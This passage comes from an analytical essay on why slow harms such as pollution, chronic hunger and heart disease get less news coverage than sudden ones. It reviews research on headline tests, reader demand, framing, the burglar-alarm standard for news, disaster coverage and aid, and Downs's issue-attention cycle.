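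Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They used a standard sentiment dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline, and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent.

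These percentages are relative to a low click rate. On average, 1.39 per cent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42 per cent, or roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 views. Other differences in wording can matter much more. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the same archive in which two headlines for the same article had click rates of 12.3 and 5.5 per cent.

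The experiments are convincing evidence about wording, but they are little help in judging whether readers prefer stories about explosions to stories about pollution, because every comparison was between two ways of describing the same story. An editor could use the result to find more readers for an article about asthma, since there are plenty of negative words for describing slow harms. Upworthy was also an unusual publisher. Robertson and colleagues found lower click rates for its later stories and took this to mean that its headline style worked best while it was new.

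Social media users add another round of selection when they choose which articles to share. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports the finding in its title and points out that this pattern gives journalists a reason to produce more negative stories. Again, this favours bad news in general. It would favour sudden harms over slow ones only if people write about sudden harms more negatively, which is plausible but a separate claim.

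AI summaries in search results may be changing the incentive to attract clicks. A 2025 Pew Research Center study of the browsing records of about 900 American adults found that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 per cent when none did. Google shows summaries more often for long questions, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. They could make slow harms more or less visible. A person can ask about coke-plant pollution without waiting for an explosion to make the news, but has to know enough to ask. If publishers lose visitors, they will also have less money for the six-week investigations that such answers depend on.

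### Offering readers the neglected subjects

Shaver and colleagues tested demand more directly. They asked people who work in international affairs to name important issues that the major media barely cover, which they called "shadow topics", and used seven of them in an experiment. Most were slow harms or close to it, including smoke from indoor cooking, seabed damage from bottom trawling, the loss of indigenous languages, abuse of elderly people, and the long-term displacement of refugees.

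The researchers then recruited 5,383 American residents for an online survey and invited them to catch up on a few news stories before it began. Each person made three choices, each time picking one of three article previews. One preview was always about a shadow topic. The other two were lightly altered versions of real front-page items, on subjects such as Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and a lawsuit between Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie.

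People chose the shadow topic 28.67 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if all the stories had been equally appealing. The researchers ran a similar experiment with 1,347 specialists (international relations scholars, think-tank staff and current or former senior officials), who saw only international headlines alongside the shadow topic. The specialists chose the shadow topic 36.62 per cent of the time.

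Shaver and colleagues concluded that the lack of coverage does not reflect a lack of demand. This slightly overstates the result for the general public. The two front-page stories shared the remaining 71.33 per cent of choices, or about 35.7 per cent each, so a shadow topic was about a fifth less popular than the average front-page story. That is a small gap for subjects that newspapers hardly cover. The result barely changed when the researchers compared the shadow topics separately with stories about single events and with stories about continuing problems. This comparison is the most relevant to slow harms, and it gives no sign that readers insist on events.

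An editor would still have reasons to hesitate. People in the experiment had to choose something, whereas a reader at home can close the page. Choosing a preview takes little effort and doesn't show that anyone would finish the article or pay for a subscription. The topics were also new, since few Americans are likely to have read much about bottom trawling. If a newspaper covered it every week, readers might lose interest by the fifth article, and slow harms need coverage for much longer than that.

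Even so, the evidence suggests that newsrooms are more to blame than readers. Readers click a little more on negative wording and somewhat less on neglected foreign subjects, but neither effect is large enough to explain why a subject would get almost no coverage. Reporting costs, the division of reporters into beats and dependence on officials are more likely explanations, although no one has measured how much each contributes.

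### One case or the general pattern

A reporter can get a slow harm into the paper by finding a person to write about, but doing so may change whom the audience blames. Shanto Iyengar studied this in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). He distinguished episodic framing, which presents an issue through a particular case or event, from thematic framing, which presents the general conditions behind it. A report about one family that can't afford heating is episodic, while one about the poverty rate and changes in welfare spending is thematic. Iyengar found that American network news in the 1980s covered crime, terrorism and poverty mostly through episodic reports.

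In his experiments, people watched a recording of several news items, one of which was either an episodic or a thematic report on the issue he was studying. Afterwards he asked them to explain, in their own words, what caused the problem and how to solve it. People who had seen a thematic report on poverty tended to hold society or the government responsible, while those who had seen a report about a particular poor person more often blamed the poor themselves. The effect varied between issues, and it was weak for unemployment, which viewers tended to blame on the economy whichever report they had seen.

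This is a problem for the usual advice to "put a human face" on a slow harm. Doing so may get the story into the bulletin but make the institutions behind the harm less visible. That could weaken accountability, because voters who think a poor family caused its own poverty have no reason to punish a minister for it.

Iyengar's result may not apply to every slow harm, though. Viewers could blame a poor adult for being poor, but they would struggle to blame a six-year-old in Clairton for having asthma. The more likely danger with pollution stories is that people blame one manager or one valve, which Iyengar's poverty experiments did not measure.

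Reporters may also have less need to feature individual people than they think. Shaver and colleagues wrote each shadow topic in up to twelve versions for the general public, including one based on a first-hand account and one that used statistics and charts instead of photographs. The version made little difference to how often people chose the story. If that holds outside a survey, a reporter could describe the general pattern without losing many readers.

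### The case for burglar alarms

Even if newsrooms could produce much more reporting on slow harms and a fair number of people would read it, that wouldn't show that popular news should work that way. In *A New Standard of News Quality*, Zaller (2003) argued that scholars judge the news by an ideal, which he called the Full News standard, that ordinary citizens can't meet and democracy doesn't need. It requires the news to give citizens the basic information to form and update opinions on all the major issues of the day, including the performance of top officials.

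In its place, he proposed that the news should work like a burglar alarm, making a loud noise about problems that need urgent attention and otherwise leaving people to their private lives. He intended this standard for local television, network news and most daily newspapers, and was content for the *New York Times* or National Public Radio to aim for fuller coverage.

Zaller adapted the idea from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to neglect its duty to supervise federal agencies. The paper distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for trouble on its own initiative, for example by reading documents and commissioning studies. In "fire alarm" oversight, it writes laws that help people with a grievance bring the problem to Congress or to senior administrators, and then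 waits to hear from them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had chosen fire alarms, which they considered more effective, rather than neglected oversight. A patrol wastes time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, and it is likely to miss violations because it can examine only a small sample of agencies' actions.

Zaller thought citizens, like Congress, have far too much to watch. He judged the alarm standard by three criteria he thought any standard of news quality should meet.

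The most important test was whether the news gives people the information they need for self-government, which for Zaller meant holding officials accountable at elections. He argued that citizens can do this without studying policy, because parties, unions and campaign groups study it for them and announce their conclusions. Anthony Downs, who later described the issue-attention cycle, pointed out in the 1950s that voters can rely on such groups if they know the groups' biases. Arthur Lupia supported this view with a study of five complicated insurance measures on the California ballot, which found that voters who knew only which side each interest group was on did nearly as well at sorting out the measures as voters who knew the details.

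Zaller's second criterion was feasibility, since a standard is no use if outlets can't afford it or people won't watch. He also argued that the voters who switch parties between elections, and so decide who wins, are mostly those who know least about politics. If the news became more demanding, they would be the first to stop following it. More detailed news could therefore leave the people who decide elections knowing less.

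The last criterion was critical potential, meaning that a standard must identify bad coverage and suggest improvements. Zaller tested this with Douglas Arnold's study of how local newspapers covered members of Congress. Of 22 members seeking re-election, five lost or came close to losing. Local papers ran an average of 81 articles on each of those five contests and about 18 on each of the other 17. Zaller regarded this as roughly the right division of effort, and thought critics should instead criticize the *Chicago Sun-Times*, which ran only 16 articles on a close race.

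These figures also support an argument about deterrence. If members of Congress know that a close race will attract heavy coverage, they have a reason to avoid giving a challenger an opening. The prospect of coverage can then improve their behaviour even in years when the alarm does not go off.

Zaller anticipated the most important objection for slow harms, that reporters would wait until "the smoldering campfire has become a forest fire". He replied that they should look for small problems and publicise them before they grow. He even allowed reporters to create drama around an important subject that lacked it. His model was the uproar in 1992 over Vice-President Dan Quayle's attack on Murphy Brown, a television character who had a child outside marriage. Within three days, the coverage had moved on to statistics about births outside marriage and the candidates' programmes for families.

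That example is better than it first appears, because the change in American families was gradual and had no date. But the news event came from a vice-president running for re-election. Zaller also conceded that he had no evidence that people learn more from dramatic coverage, and he wanted researchers to test whether they do.

### Bennett's reply

Bennett replied that Zaller had presented the worst habits of the news as an ideal. Journalists already sounded alarms all the time, he argued, many of them about trivial or non-existent problems. His main example was crime in the early 1990s. Murder rates were falling and other serious crime was flat, but news reports of violent crime multiplied. Politicians then found that crime aroused voters, and states passed "three strikes" laws that sent large numbers of people to prison, often for relatively minor offences. Bennett also cited Thomas Patterson's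 finding that many people who had given up on the news blamed its negative and alarmist content.

Bennett's second complaint, which has more to do with slow harms, was that Zaller's standard makes no provision for problems that don't set off an alarm. He thought Zaller had tacitly assumed that the government works well whenever nobody is complaining. Zaller welcomed the light coverage of uncompetitive congressional races because no serious challenger had found fault with the incumbents. Bennett answered that the lack of competition might itself be the problem. Incumbents and many interest groups are best placed to raise the alarm, but they are the least likely to do so because they benefit from safe seats.

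Reporters can't easily reduce both missed harms and false alarms by becoming more or less cautious. Imagine that a country has 1,000 possible slow harms, of which 20 are real. If reporters sound the alarm on fairly weak evidence, they might catch 18 of the 20, but also raise false alarms about 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in six would be genuine, and people would soon stop listening. If reporters demand much stronger evidence, they might raise only 10 false alarms, but catch only 10 of the real harms. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off arises whenever real problems are rare. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence about each possible harm, and getting it requires a patrol, which means sending someone to look before there is any sign of trouble.

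Bennett reached a similar view from his knowledge of newsrooms. He thought journalists who aim for something like Full News, knowing they will fall short, are better at telling real alarms from false ones. On this view, a newsroom that gave up Full News for the alarm standard would get worse at judging alarms.

Congress may not rely only on fire alarms either. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. This weakens the inference from Congress to the news, since Congress's fire alarms may work as well as they do partly because its members also look for problems themselves. Selin's analysis was exploratory and used a broad definition of oversight, so it doesn't show that Congress prefers patrols.

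### What would set off the alarm

The alarm standard works fairly well for sudden harms. The gas explosion at the Clairton coke plant drew public attention, and reporters could then look into the plant's history of violations, so residents didn't need a newspaper that had been studying coke plants all year.

For a slow harm to be noticed, a person or organisation has to take the same measurement for years and compare it with the right thing. Suppose that a state inspects 2 per cent fewer bridges each year. An auditor who raises the alarm whenever inspections fall by 5 per cent in a single year will never raise it, although after 20 years the state will be inspecting a third fewer bridges. Another auditor with the same records, who raises the alarm when inspections fall below 80 per cent of the original number, will do so after 12 years. Because the second auditor uses a fixed starting point,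 there is a date on which inspections fall below the threshold, and a reporter can write about it that day.

McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms depend on people who know they have a grievance. A company that loses a licence knows it at once and can hire a lawyer, but a driver who crosses an uninspected bridge has lost nothing yet, and a Clairton resident with asthma can't tell which attacks came from the plant. When the damage is spread thinly, each person also has an incentive to let someone else complain. Zaller preferred the metaphor of a burglar alarm partly because it suggests catching a rascal in the act, which fits slow harms even less well because many of them have no culprit.

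Campaign groups can fill part of the gap. Industrious Labs gave reporters something to write about by estimating the deaths from Clairton's pollution, though it was not a victim of that pollution. Zaller relied on interest groups to monitor problems in this way. It works when a group cares about the harm, can afford to measure it and has access to the data, which in Clairton's case came from the industry.

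The alarm standard is therefore reasonable for popular news about harms that someone else already monitors. Newsrooms can go years without covering bridge safety if inspectors are checking the bridges and are free to speak up about faults. The standard works poorly when nobody is checking, and it fails most seriously when the slow harm is a decline in the checking itself. A state that leaves inspectors' jobs unfilled loses the people who would have told reporters that the bridges were getting worse.

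## How much coverage slow harms lose

Researchers have compared news coverage with disaster databases and death registers, and found very large gaps in coverage. These comparisons test premise 2, that slow harms get less coverage than sudden harms of equal size. It is harder to tell how much of each gap comes from slowness, because slow and sudden harms also differ in where they happen, whom they hurt and what anyone can do about them.

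### Disasters on the American evening news

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, the economists Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) checked which of 5,212 natural disasters US television news covered. The disasters took place in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002 and came from EM-DAT, the database that Joye used for the Belgian newspapers. EM-DAT includes an event if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Eisensee and Strömberg searched an archive of more than 30,000 evening broadcasts by ABC, CBS, NBC and, from 1995, CNN. They counted a disaster as covered if the headline or summary of a story named both the country and the type of disaster between two days before the start date and 40 days after it.

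The networks covered roughly one disaster in ten, and most of those appeared on a single day. The type of disaster made a great difference:

| Type of disaster | Number | Share covered | Deaths needed to match one death in an eruption | Share receiving US relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | 102 | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 559 | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Fire | 129 | 14% | 12 | 13% |
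| Storm | 1,175 | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 1,675 | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Landslide | 310 | 7% | 882 | 6% |
| Epidemic | 737 | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 326 | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Cold wave | 114 | 6% | 3,150 | 1% |
| Food shortage | 38 | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

For every person who dies in a volcanic eruption, 38,920 would have to die in a food shortage for the networks to be as likely to cover the shortage. To calculate this ratio, Eisensee and Strömberg compared disasters while holding constant the country, year, month and numbers of people killed and affected. They found that a food shortage was 64 percentage points less likely than an eruption to make the news. Each tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of coverage by about 14 points, so closing the gap takes about 4.6 tenfold increases, which multiplies the deaths by nearly 40,000.

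The exact figure deserves little trust. Three per cent of 38 food shortages is one food shortage, so the estimate depends on very few cases. The method also magnifies small errors, because it turns percentage points into multiples. The standard error for food shortages was ten points, and taking ten points off the gap would cut the ratio to about 7,500. (The article's introduction rounds the ratio to 40,000 and attaches it to drought, but the results give 2,395 for drought.)

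The search method also undercounts coverage of slow disasters. An earthquake has a clear start date, but the people who maintain the database have to choose one for a famine. If they enter March and the networks first report the famine in July, it counts as ignored.

Even with perfect dates, the table would be mixed evidence about speed. Droughts and food shortages are near the bottom, as premise 2 predicts, but so are cold waves, which can be over in days. Landslides take minutes, yet it still takes 882 landslide deaths to match one death in an eruption. So something other than speed makes a difference of several hundred times among fast disasters, while going from a landslide to a drought adds less than a factor of three. One candidate is pictures, since a disaster can be fast without being spectacular. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development, wrote that wars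 and famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on" than earthquakes or eruptions.

More recent data from other countries give a similar ranking. In *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) matched 3,769 disasters with about 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 outlets in 123 countries. They measured how much more often foreign outlets wrote about a country in the three days after a disaster began there. Coverage rose by 7.4 per cent after earthquakes, 2.9 per cent after technological accidents such as transport crashes, 2.1 per cent after wildfires and 1.3 per cent after storms. They found no reliable rise after droughts, floods or extreme temperatures.

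A three-day window is far too short for droughts, and widening it to a week on each side, as Fetzer and Garg did to check their results, hardly helps. The result for floods is more informative. Many floods arrive within hours, so slowness can't be the main reason foreign outlets pass over them.

Fetzer and Garg also found that coverage rises substantially once a disaster kills more than about 20 people. Harms that kill people one at a time may therefore miss out on this extra coverage. Pollution from the Clairton coke plant, for example, may kill more than 20 people a year without ever killing 20 on the same day.

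### The Olympics as a natural experiment

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which made relief available.

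Comparing two storms can't show that coverage brought the relief, since the earlier one may have been worse in ways the death toll doesn't measure. The same problem affects all 5,212 disasters, because a severe disaster attracts both reporters and aid. Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changed the amount of coverage without changing how much help people needed. They used the Olympic Games, which have no effect on how many people die in a foreign earthquake. During the 18 Games in the period they studied, the networks broadcast an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day, in programmes that mostly lasted half an hour.

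A second measure of competing news was the number of minutes a typical broadcast gave to its top three items. This reached 16 and a half minutes, the highest figure of 1995, on the day of the O.J. Simpson murder verdict.

Disasters during the Olympic Games were about 5 percentage points less likely to get on the news and 6 points less likely to receive American relief. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster during the Games would have to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. To check whether the Games might distract officials directly, regardless of news coverage, they left out the four summer Games that had caused political trouble (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984). The effect on relief was just as strong.

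How much news coverage raises the chance of relief depends on the disaster. Researchers thought the average increase was unlikely to be more than about 16 percentage points, because an enormous earthquake will get relief and a small landslide probably won't, whether or not the news covers them. For disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, they estimated an increase of about 70 points, with a wide margin of error.

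This is good evidence that a lack of coverage can deprive people of help, but it comes mostly from sudden disasters, and the relief figures for droughts support it less clearly. The networks covered 4 per cent of droughts, but 30 per cent received relief, a higher share than for eruptions or earthquakes. Droughts affect far more people, 5.7 million on average compared with about 39,000 for an eruption, so one would expect them to receive relief more often. Still, American officials must have learned about most of the droughts that received relief without the evening news. The United States had ambassadors in the affected countries and an office whose job was to respond. This is another reason to doubt that problems are corrected only when the public is paying attention.

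### Famine and chronic hunger

Eisensee and Strömberg thought their results conflicted with a claim by the Indian economist Amartya Sen, who had written that newspapers report famine but neglect chronic hunger. Sen argued in the 1980s that India had avoided famine since independence because its government "cannot afford to fail to take prompt action" when mass starvation threatens. He said newspapers helped by making the facts known and forcing politicians to respond.

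Sen's main contrast was with the Bengal famine of 1943, which he witnessed as a child. In a passage reproduced by ThePrint, an Indian news site, he wrote that the colonial authorities restricted what the Indian press could report and that British-owned papers voluntarily kept quiet as part of the war effort. For months, thousands of people died every week without any official famine relief. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze made a similar argument about China, where there was no free press to report a famine that killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people from 1958 to 1961.

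Sen's 1990 lecture *Public Action to Remedy Hunger* (Sen, 1998) distinguished famine, which is violent but passes, from endemic undernourishment, which is less spectacular but persists. An essay on the news site India Together called India's record against famine creditable but found no similar success against the chronic hunger that blights hundreds of millions of lives. In *Beyond the Bubble*, a review of Sen's work in The Caravan, a journalist who had reported on the Sahariya, a poor community in central India, recalled that a handful of starvation deaths was enough to make the state act quickly, but persistent malnutrition never made a story that interested editors and readers in Delhi.

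Sen's comparison separates speed from other differences better than the disaster databases do, because famine and chronic hunger can occur in the same country, affect the same poor families and have the same newspapers to report them. Slowness is a matter of degree, so how much coverage a slow harm loses depends on what it competes with. A famine is slower than an earthquake but faster than decades of undernourishment, which explains how it could be the newsworthy harm for Sen and one of the least newsworthy for Eisensee and Strömberg.

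But famine and chronic hunger still need different remedies, and Drèze and Sen covered them in separate parts of *Hunger and Public Action* (1989). To prevent famine, they proposed early warning and plans to employ people who could not otherwise buy food. A government can do this for one bad season and then stop. Reducing chronic hunger takes years of spending on people who remain poor, so a government might neglect it even if newspapers covered it every day.

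The historical evidence isn't settled either. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) disputed the claim that democracy and a free press prevent famine, using the Indian state of Bihar as a counterexample. Newspapers also don't always ignore chronic hunger. In an interview with India Together, Drèze described a useful shift in media attention from starvation deaths to chronic hunger, and gave part of the credit to the Right to Food campaign, which had supplied journalists with material. Neither he nor Sen counted stories in these works, so they based their contrast between famine and chronic hunger on knowledge of India and on the different outcomes of the two.

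Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, tested part of the argument with data from 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They reasoned that some politicians help people in need only when it wins votes, and that voters can reward help only if they hear about it. They therefore expected state governments to respond more strongly to a bad harvest where more people read newspapers.

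In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10 per cent fall in food production went with a 1 per cent increase in the grain that the government distributed to the public. In a state at the 75th percentile for circulation, the increase was 2.28 per cent. Spending on disaster relief also rose more in response to flood damage where circulation was higher. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for these results, while the circulation of English and Hindi papers made no detectable difference. This makes it less likely that newspaper circulation was merely a sign of wealth or education, which would probably have raised the circulation of English papers too.

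Besley and Burgess measured newspaper circulation rather than what journalists wrote, so they couldn't tell whether chronic hunger lost coverage. They also found that, after controlling for lasting differences between states and for changes over time that affected all states, neither food distribution nor disaster relief varied with the poverty rate. That fits Sen's view that Indian governments reacted to shocks more than to lasting poverty. But states with more newspaper readers also distributed more food in general, which Besley and Burgess interpreted mainly as an effort against long-term food insecurity. If so, newspapers may have helped against chronic hunger too, though less visibly than against famine.

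### Deaths compared with coverage

In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared the deaths reported in two American newspapers with official death statistics. They found that the papers gave violent deaths far more space than their share of actual deaths, and deaths from disease far less.

Later researchers have found the same pattern with larger archives. Owen Shen, a student in California, compared American death records with articles in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. According to Nieman Lab (2019), which covers the news industry, he found that heart disease got about a tenth of the coverage its share of deaths would suggest, while homicide got 31 times its proportionate share and terrorism 3,900 times. The comparison covered 1999 to 2016, according to Public Health Post's *Death Watch*.

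Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with the number of articles mentioning each cause in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the website of Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 per cent of these deaths but received 7 per cent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. The three outlets differed little despite their different politics, which suggests that the pattern comes from something journalists share.

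In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. The figure for terrorism is so high partly because terrorists killed only 16 people in the United States that year. If they had killed 32, the same coverage would have given half the ratio. An article that mentions terrorism can also be about a trial, a new law or an attack abroad, and report no American deaths.

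The choice of causes also exaggerates the contrast. Our World in Data started with the 12 leading causes of death and added homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism because they get a lot of media attention, so the list was bound to include some heavily covered causes. This doesn't explain why heart disease gets so little coverage, but each cause's share would look different with another list.

Homicide and accidents are the most useful comparison for testing the effect of speed, because both usually kill quickly. Accidents caused 7.8 per cent of the deaths and received 9.7 per cent of the coverage in the *New York Times*, about 1.2 times their share. Heart disease received about a tenth of its share. Relative to the deaths they caused, accidents therefore received roughly 13 times as much coverage as heart disease, and homicide received about 35 times as much as accidents. Unlike most accidents,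 a murder has someone to blame, and on these figures that may matter even more than speed. This fits the preference for identifiable actors in premise 1 better than the preference for short events.

Heart disease is also an imperfect example of a slow harm. It develops over years in each patient, but the national toll has not been building up unnoticed, because death rates have fallen and every doctor knows about the disease.

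### Should coverage follow deaths?

Nobody involved in these comparisons thinks that newspapers should cover causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill. Acisu (2025), one of the Our World in Data authors, wrote in a note on the method that the team never expected an exact match. The team also concedes in its article that a newspaper that constantly covered heart disease and kidney failure would be boring and would soon go out of business.

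Part of the objection is that sparse coverage of a constant, familiar risk is not a failure, because repeating the risk gives readers no new information. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and a reader who knew that yesterday learns nothing from hearing it again today. As FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) put it, not many people care that mortality rates are the same as they were yesterday.

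But the argument doesn't apply to a risk that is getting worse. Suppose deaths from a disease rise from 2,000 a day to 2,020. Chance alone typically moves a daily count of that size by about 45, so no single day would look unusual. Over a year, the higher rate would add 7,300 deaths, while chance typically moves the annual total by only about 850. As with the bridge inspections, the rise shows up only when somebody compares longer periods. Even a newspaper that printed only what was new would then have a good reason to report it.

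There is some evidence that journalists don't respond much to changes in death tolls. Citing Isch (2025), Our World in Data reports that changes in death rates account for a tiny fraction of the changes in media coverage. This suggests that constant tolls aren't the only reason journalists neglect common diseases, because coverage would otherwise rise and fall with the tolls. Because of the same neglect, people who rely on the news could easily have missed that cancer death rates among American adults have fallen dramatically since the 1990s.

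Another part of the objection is that coverage should be compared with years of life lost rather than deaths. This would narrow the gap, because murder victims are often young and heart disease mostly kills older people, but it couldn't close a gap of 43 to one. If the average person who dies of heart disease loses even three years of life, the average murder victim would have to lose 129. A murder also raises questions that heart disease doesn't, about who did it, whether the police will catch them and whether the state can protect people. These are legitimate reasons for extra coverage, but no one has worked out how much they justify.

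The objection doesn't refute premise 2, because the premise describes how much coverage slow harms get, not how much they deserve. It does weaken the inference from that premise to the conclusion that they get too little. Low coverage of heart disease may do limited harm, since doctors and health departments are working on it anyway. Low coverage matters more for harms that nobody is measuring, but these studies' comparisons leave those out because they don't appear in the registers and databases the studies use.

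Differences in place, victims and remedy could also explain the gaps. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster in Africa has to kill 45 times as many people as one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage. Many droughts and food shortages happen in Africa. They controlled for place by comparing different types of disaster in the same country, but they couldn't control for who the victims were within a country or how easily a camera crew could reach them.

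Grossman (2024), in *No relief*, argues that asking for foreign aid in a drought makes a government look incompetent, because a drought gives it time to prepare. Leaders who worry about this might also prefer that reporters stay away. Slowness would then reduce coverage through the government's embarrassment rather than through newsroom preferences.

To isolate the effect of speed, a researcher would have to compare the same hazard at two speeds, such as a poison that escapes from one factory in an afternoon and from another over ten years, killing similar numbers of people in similar towns. None of these researchers had cases like that. Their evidence supports a narrower version of premise 2, that harms with neither a spectacle nor a culprit get far less coverage than others of the same size. Many slow harms have neither, so they lose coverage whether or not slowness is the cause. A slow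 harm with a culprit or a striking picture might lose much less.

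## The issue-attention cycle and its tests

Some slow harms do get heavy coverage for a while, but premise 4 holds that public concern tends to fade before anyone has solved the problem. The idea comes from *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972). Anthony Downs wrote it two years after the first Earth Day, when millions of Americans demonstrated for a cleaner environment, and he wanted to know how long their interest would last. He relied on his own impressions of American politics and didn't count news stories or poll answers, so other researchers had to test the idea.

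### From alarm to limbo

According to Downs, public attention to a domestic problem passes through five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and may already alarm experts or campaigners, but most people pay it little attention. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at this stage than when the public took an interest, citing racism, poverty and malnutrition. Poverty broadly fits, since the official American rate fell from about 22 per cent in 1959 to 19 per cent in 1964, the year President Johnson declared war on it. But a slow harm builds up, so it is normally worse by the time people notice. For example, the air held more carbon dioxide when climate change became a public issue than when only scientists were worried.

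The second stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". Something dramatic, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, makes the public suddenly aware of the problem and confident that the country can fix it fairly soon. Politicians feel strong pressure to agree. Downs traced this confidence to an American habit of treating obstacles to progress as external to the structure of society, so that enough effort could remove them without fundamental change. He thought older and "perhaps wiser" cultures were more willing to accept that some problems have no complete solution.

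People then begin to realise that significant progress would take both money and sacrifices, because many problems come from arrangements that benefit someone, often millions of people. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, but they also let their owners travel where they like. New technology can sometimes remove a harm without requiring anyone to give up anything except money, and Downs thought Americans initially expect this for nearly every problem. Technology couldn't help with segregated suburbs, because many well-off white residents valued their distance from poor and black people.

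This third stage turns almost imperceptibly into the fourth, a gradual decline of interest. Downs wrote that as people become more aware of the cost, some get discouraged, some feel threatened by the problem and suppress thoughts about it, and others get bored. Most people feel a mixture. Meanwhile, a newer problem is usually reaching its own stage of alarmed discovery and draws attention away.

The mix of discouragement, boredom and feeling threatened matters more than Downs suggested. A discouraged person might come back to the subject after seeing evidence of progress, but it would do little for someone who is bored. A person who feels threatened by the cost might need a cheaper remedy. All three reactions would produce the same falling line on a graph of public interest, so a campaigner couldn't tell from the graph which approach to try.

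In the last stage, the problem enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest". This differs from the pre-problem stage because new agencies, programmes and laws may have been created while people were interested, and these almost always persist. The problem can also regain prominence by becoming attached to another one. Downs therefore thought that problems that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention and effort, on average, than those the public has yet to discover. People who cite him for the view that the public forgets tend to omit this.

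He also claimed that public perceptions of most "crises" reflect this cycle of interest and boredom more than changes in real conditions. Attitudes to the environment, for example, had changed much faster than the environment itself. Dunlap, Lutzenhiser and Rosa, in *Understanding Environmental Problems*, likewise write that severe pollution sometimes caused little concern in past decades, and that later attention to air pollution varied considerably even when measured levels hardly changed.

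But Downs also thought the most obvious reason for the new interest in the environment was that conditions had recently become visibly worse, with smog over the cities and oil spills at sea. Both claims can be true, since a real decline may alarm people while the cycle determines how quickly their interest rises and fades. On that reading, a sudden rise or a gradual fall in interest is not evidence that the problem itself has just grown or shrunk.

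### Which problems fade, and why pollution might last

Downs thought that problems which go through the cycle generally share three features. First, a minority suffers from the problem much more than most people do. Poverty, crime and poor public transport each hurt millions of Americans, but usually less than 15 per cent of the population, so the majority have no constant reminder. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Downs's example was the ban on spending fuel taxes on public transport, which suited car owners and the highway lobby while the urban poor went without buses and trains. Third, the problem isn't exciting, or has stopped being exciting. When television showed riots every night, viewers thought about the causes, but they lost interest in them once the riots stopped or the coverage thinned out.

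Pollution from the Clairton coke plant meets all three conditions. It mainly affects people who live nearby, it comes from a business that supplies jobs and steel, and on most days there is nothing to film.

Yet Downs expected the environment to fade more slowly than other issues. Fortunato and Penteado (2018), in *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI*, a Brazilian review of his theory, list the five reasons he gave, all of which concern pollution:

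- Many kinds of pollution are easy to see and clearly threatening.
- Pollution threatens a large part of the population.
- People can blame it on a small group of rich and powerful "villains", who could supposedly clean up if they wanted to.
- Companies that sell pollution control profit from the problem, and Downs had already noticed several with names beginning in "eco".
- The idea of improving the environment is so vague that almost anyone can present their own cause as part of it.

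Several of these reasons are exceptions to Downs's own conditions. If pollution threatens most people, the sufferers aren't a minority, and a villain makes a dull subject more exciting. He still expected the environment to end up in limbo. He believed that by 1972 Americans had reached the third stage and were starting to see that cleaner surroundings might conflict with the houses, second cars and appliances they wanted. He didn't expect them to stop wanting these things.

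Downs's reasons for expecting attention to the environment to last fit smog better than they fit many slow harms. Carbon dioxide is invisible and almost everyone's way of life produces some of it, so climate change has neither an easily seen threat nor a short list of culprits. Attention to some slow harms should therefore fade faster than he predicted for the environment.

### What would count against the theory

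Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) points out that Downs was ambiguous about which problems go through the cycle. He wrote on the first page of his essay that it influences attitudes to "most key domestic problems", and three pages later that "not all" major social problems go through it. The statements are compatible, but they make the theory hard to disprove, because a supporter can call a problem that stays prominent for 30 years an exception. Downs's three conditions don't settle which problems are exceptions, because he said only that problems in the cycle "generally" have them "to some degree".

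It is also unclear whether people realise the cost before or after the government acts. Peters and Hogwood thought this made a large difference. If the public becomes discouraged before a law passes, it may get nothing, but after that there is already a law and an agency that won't disappear just because interest declines. In practice the costs often become clear only when officials try to carry out the law.

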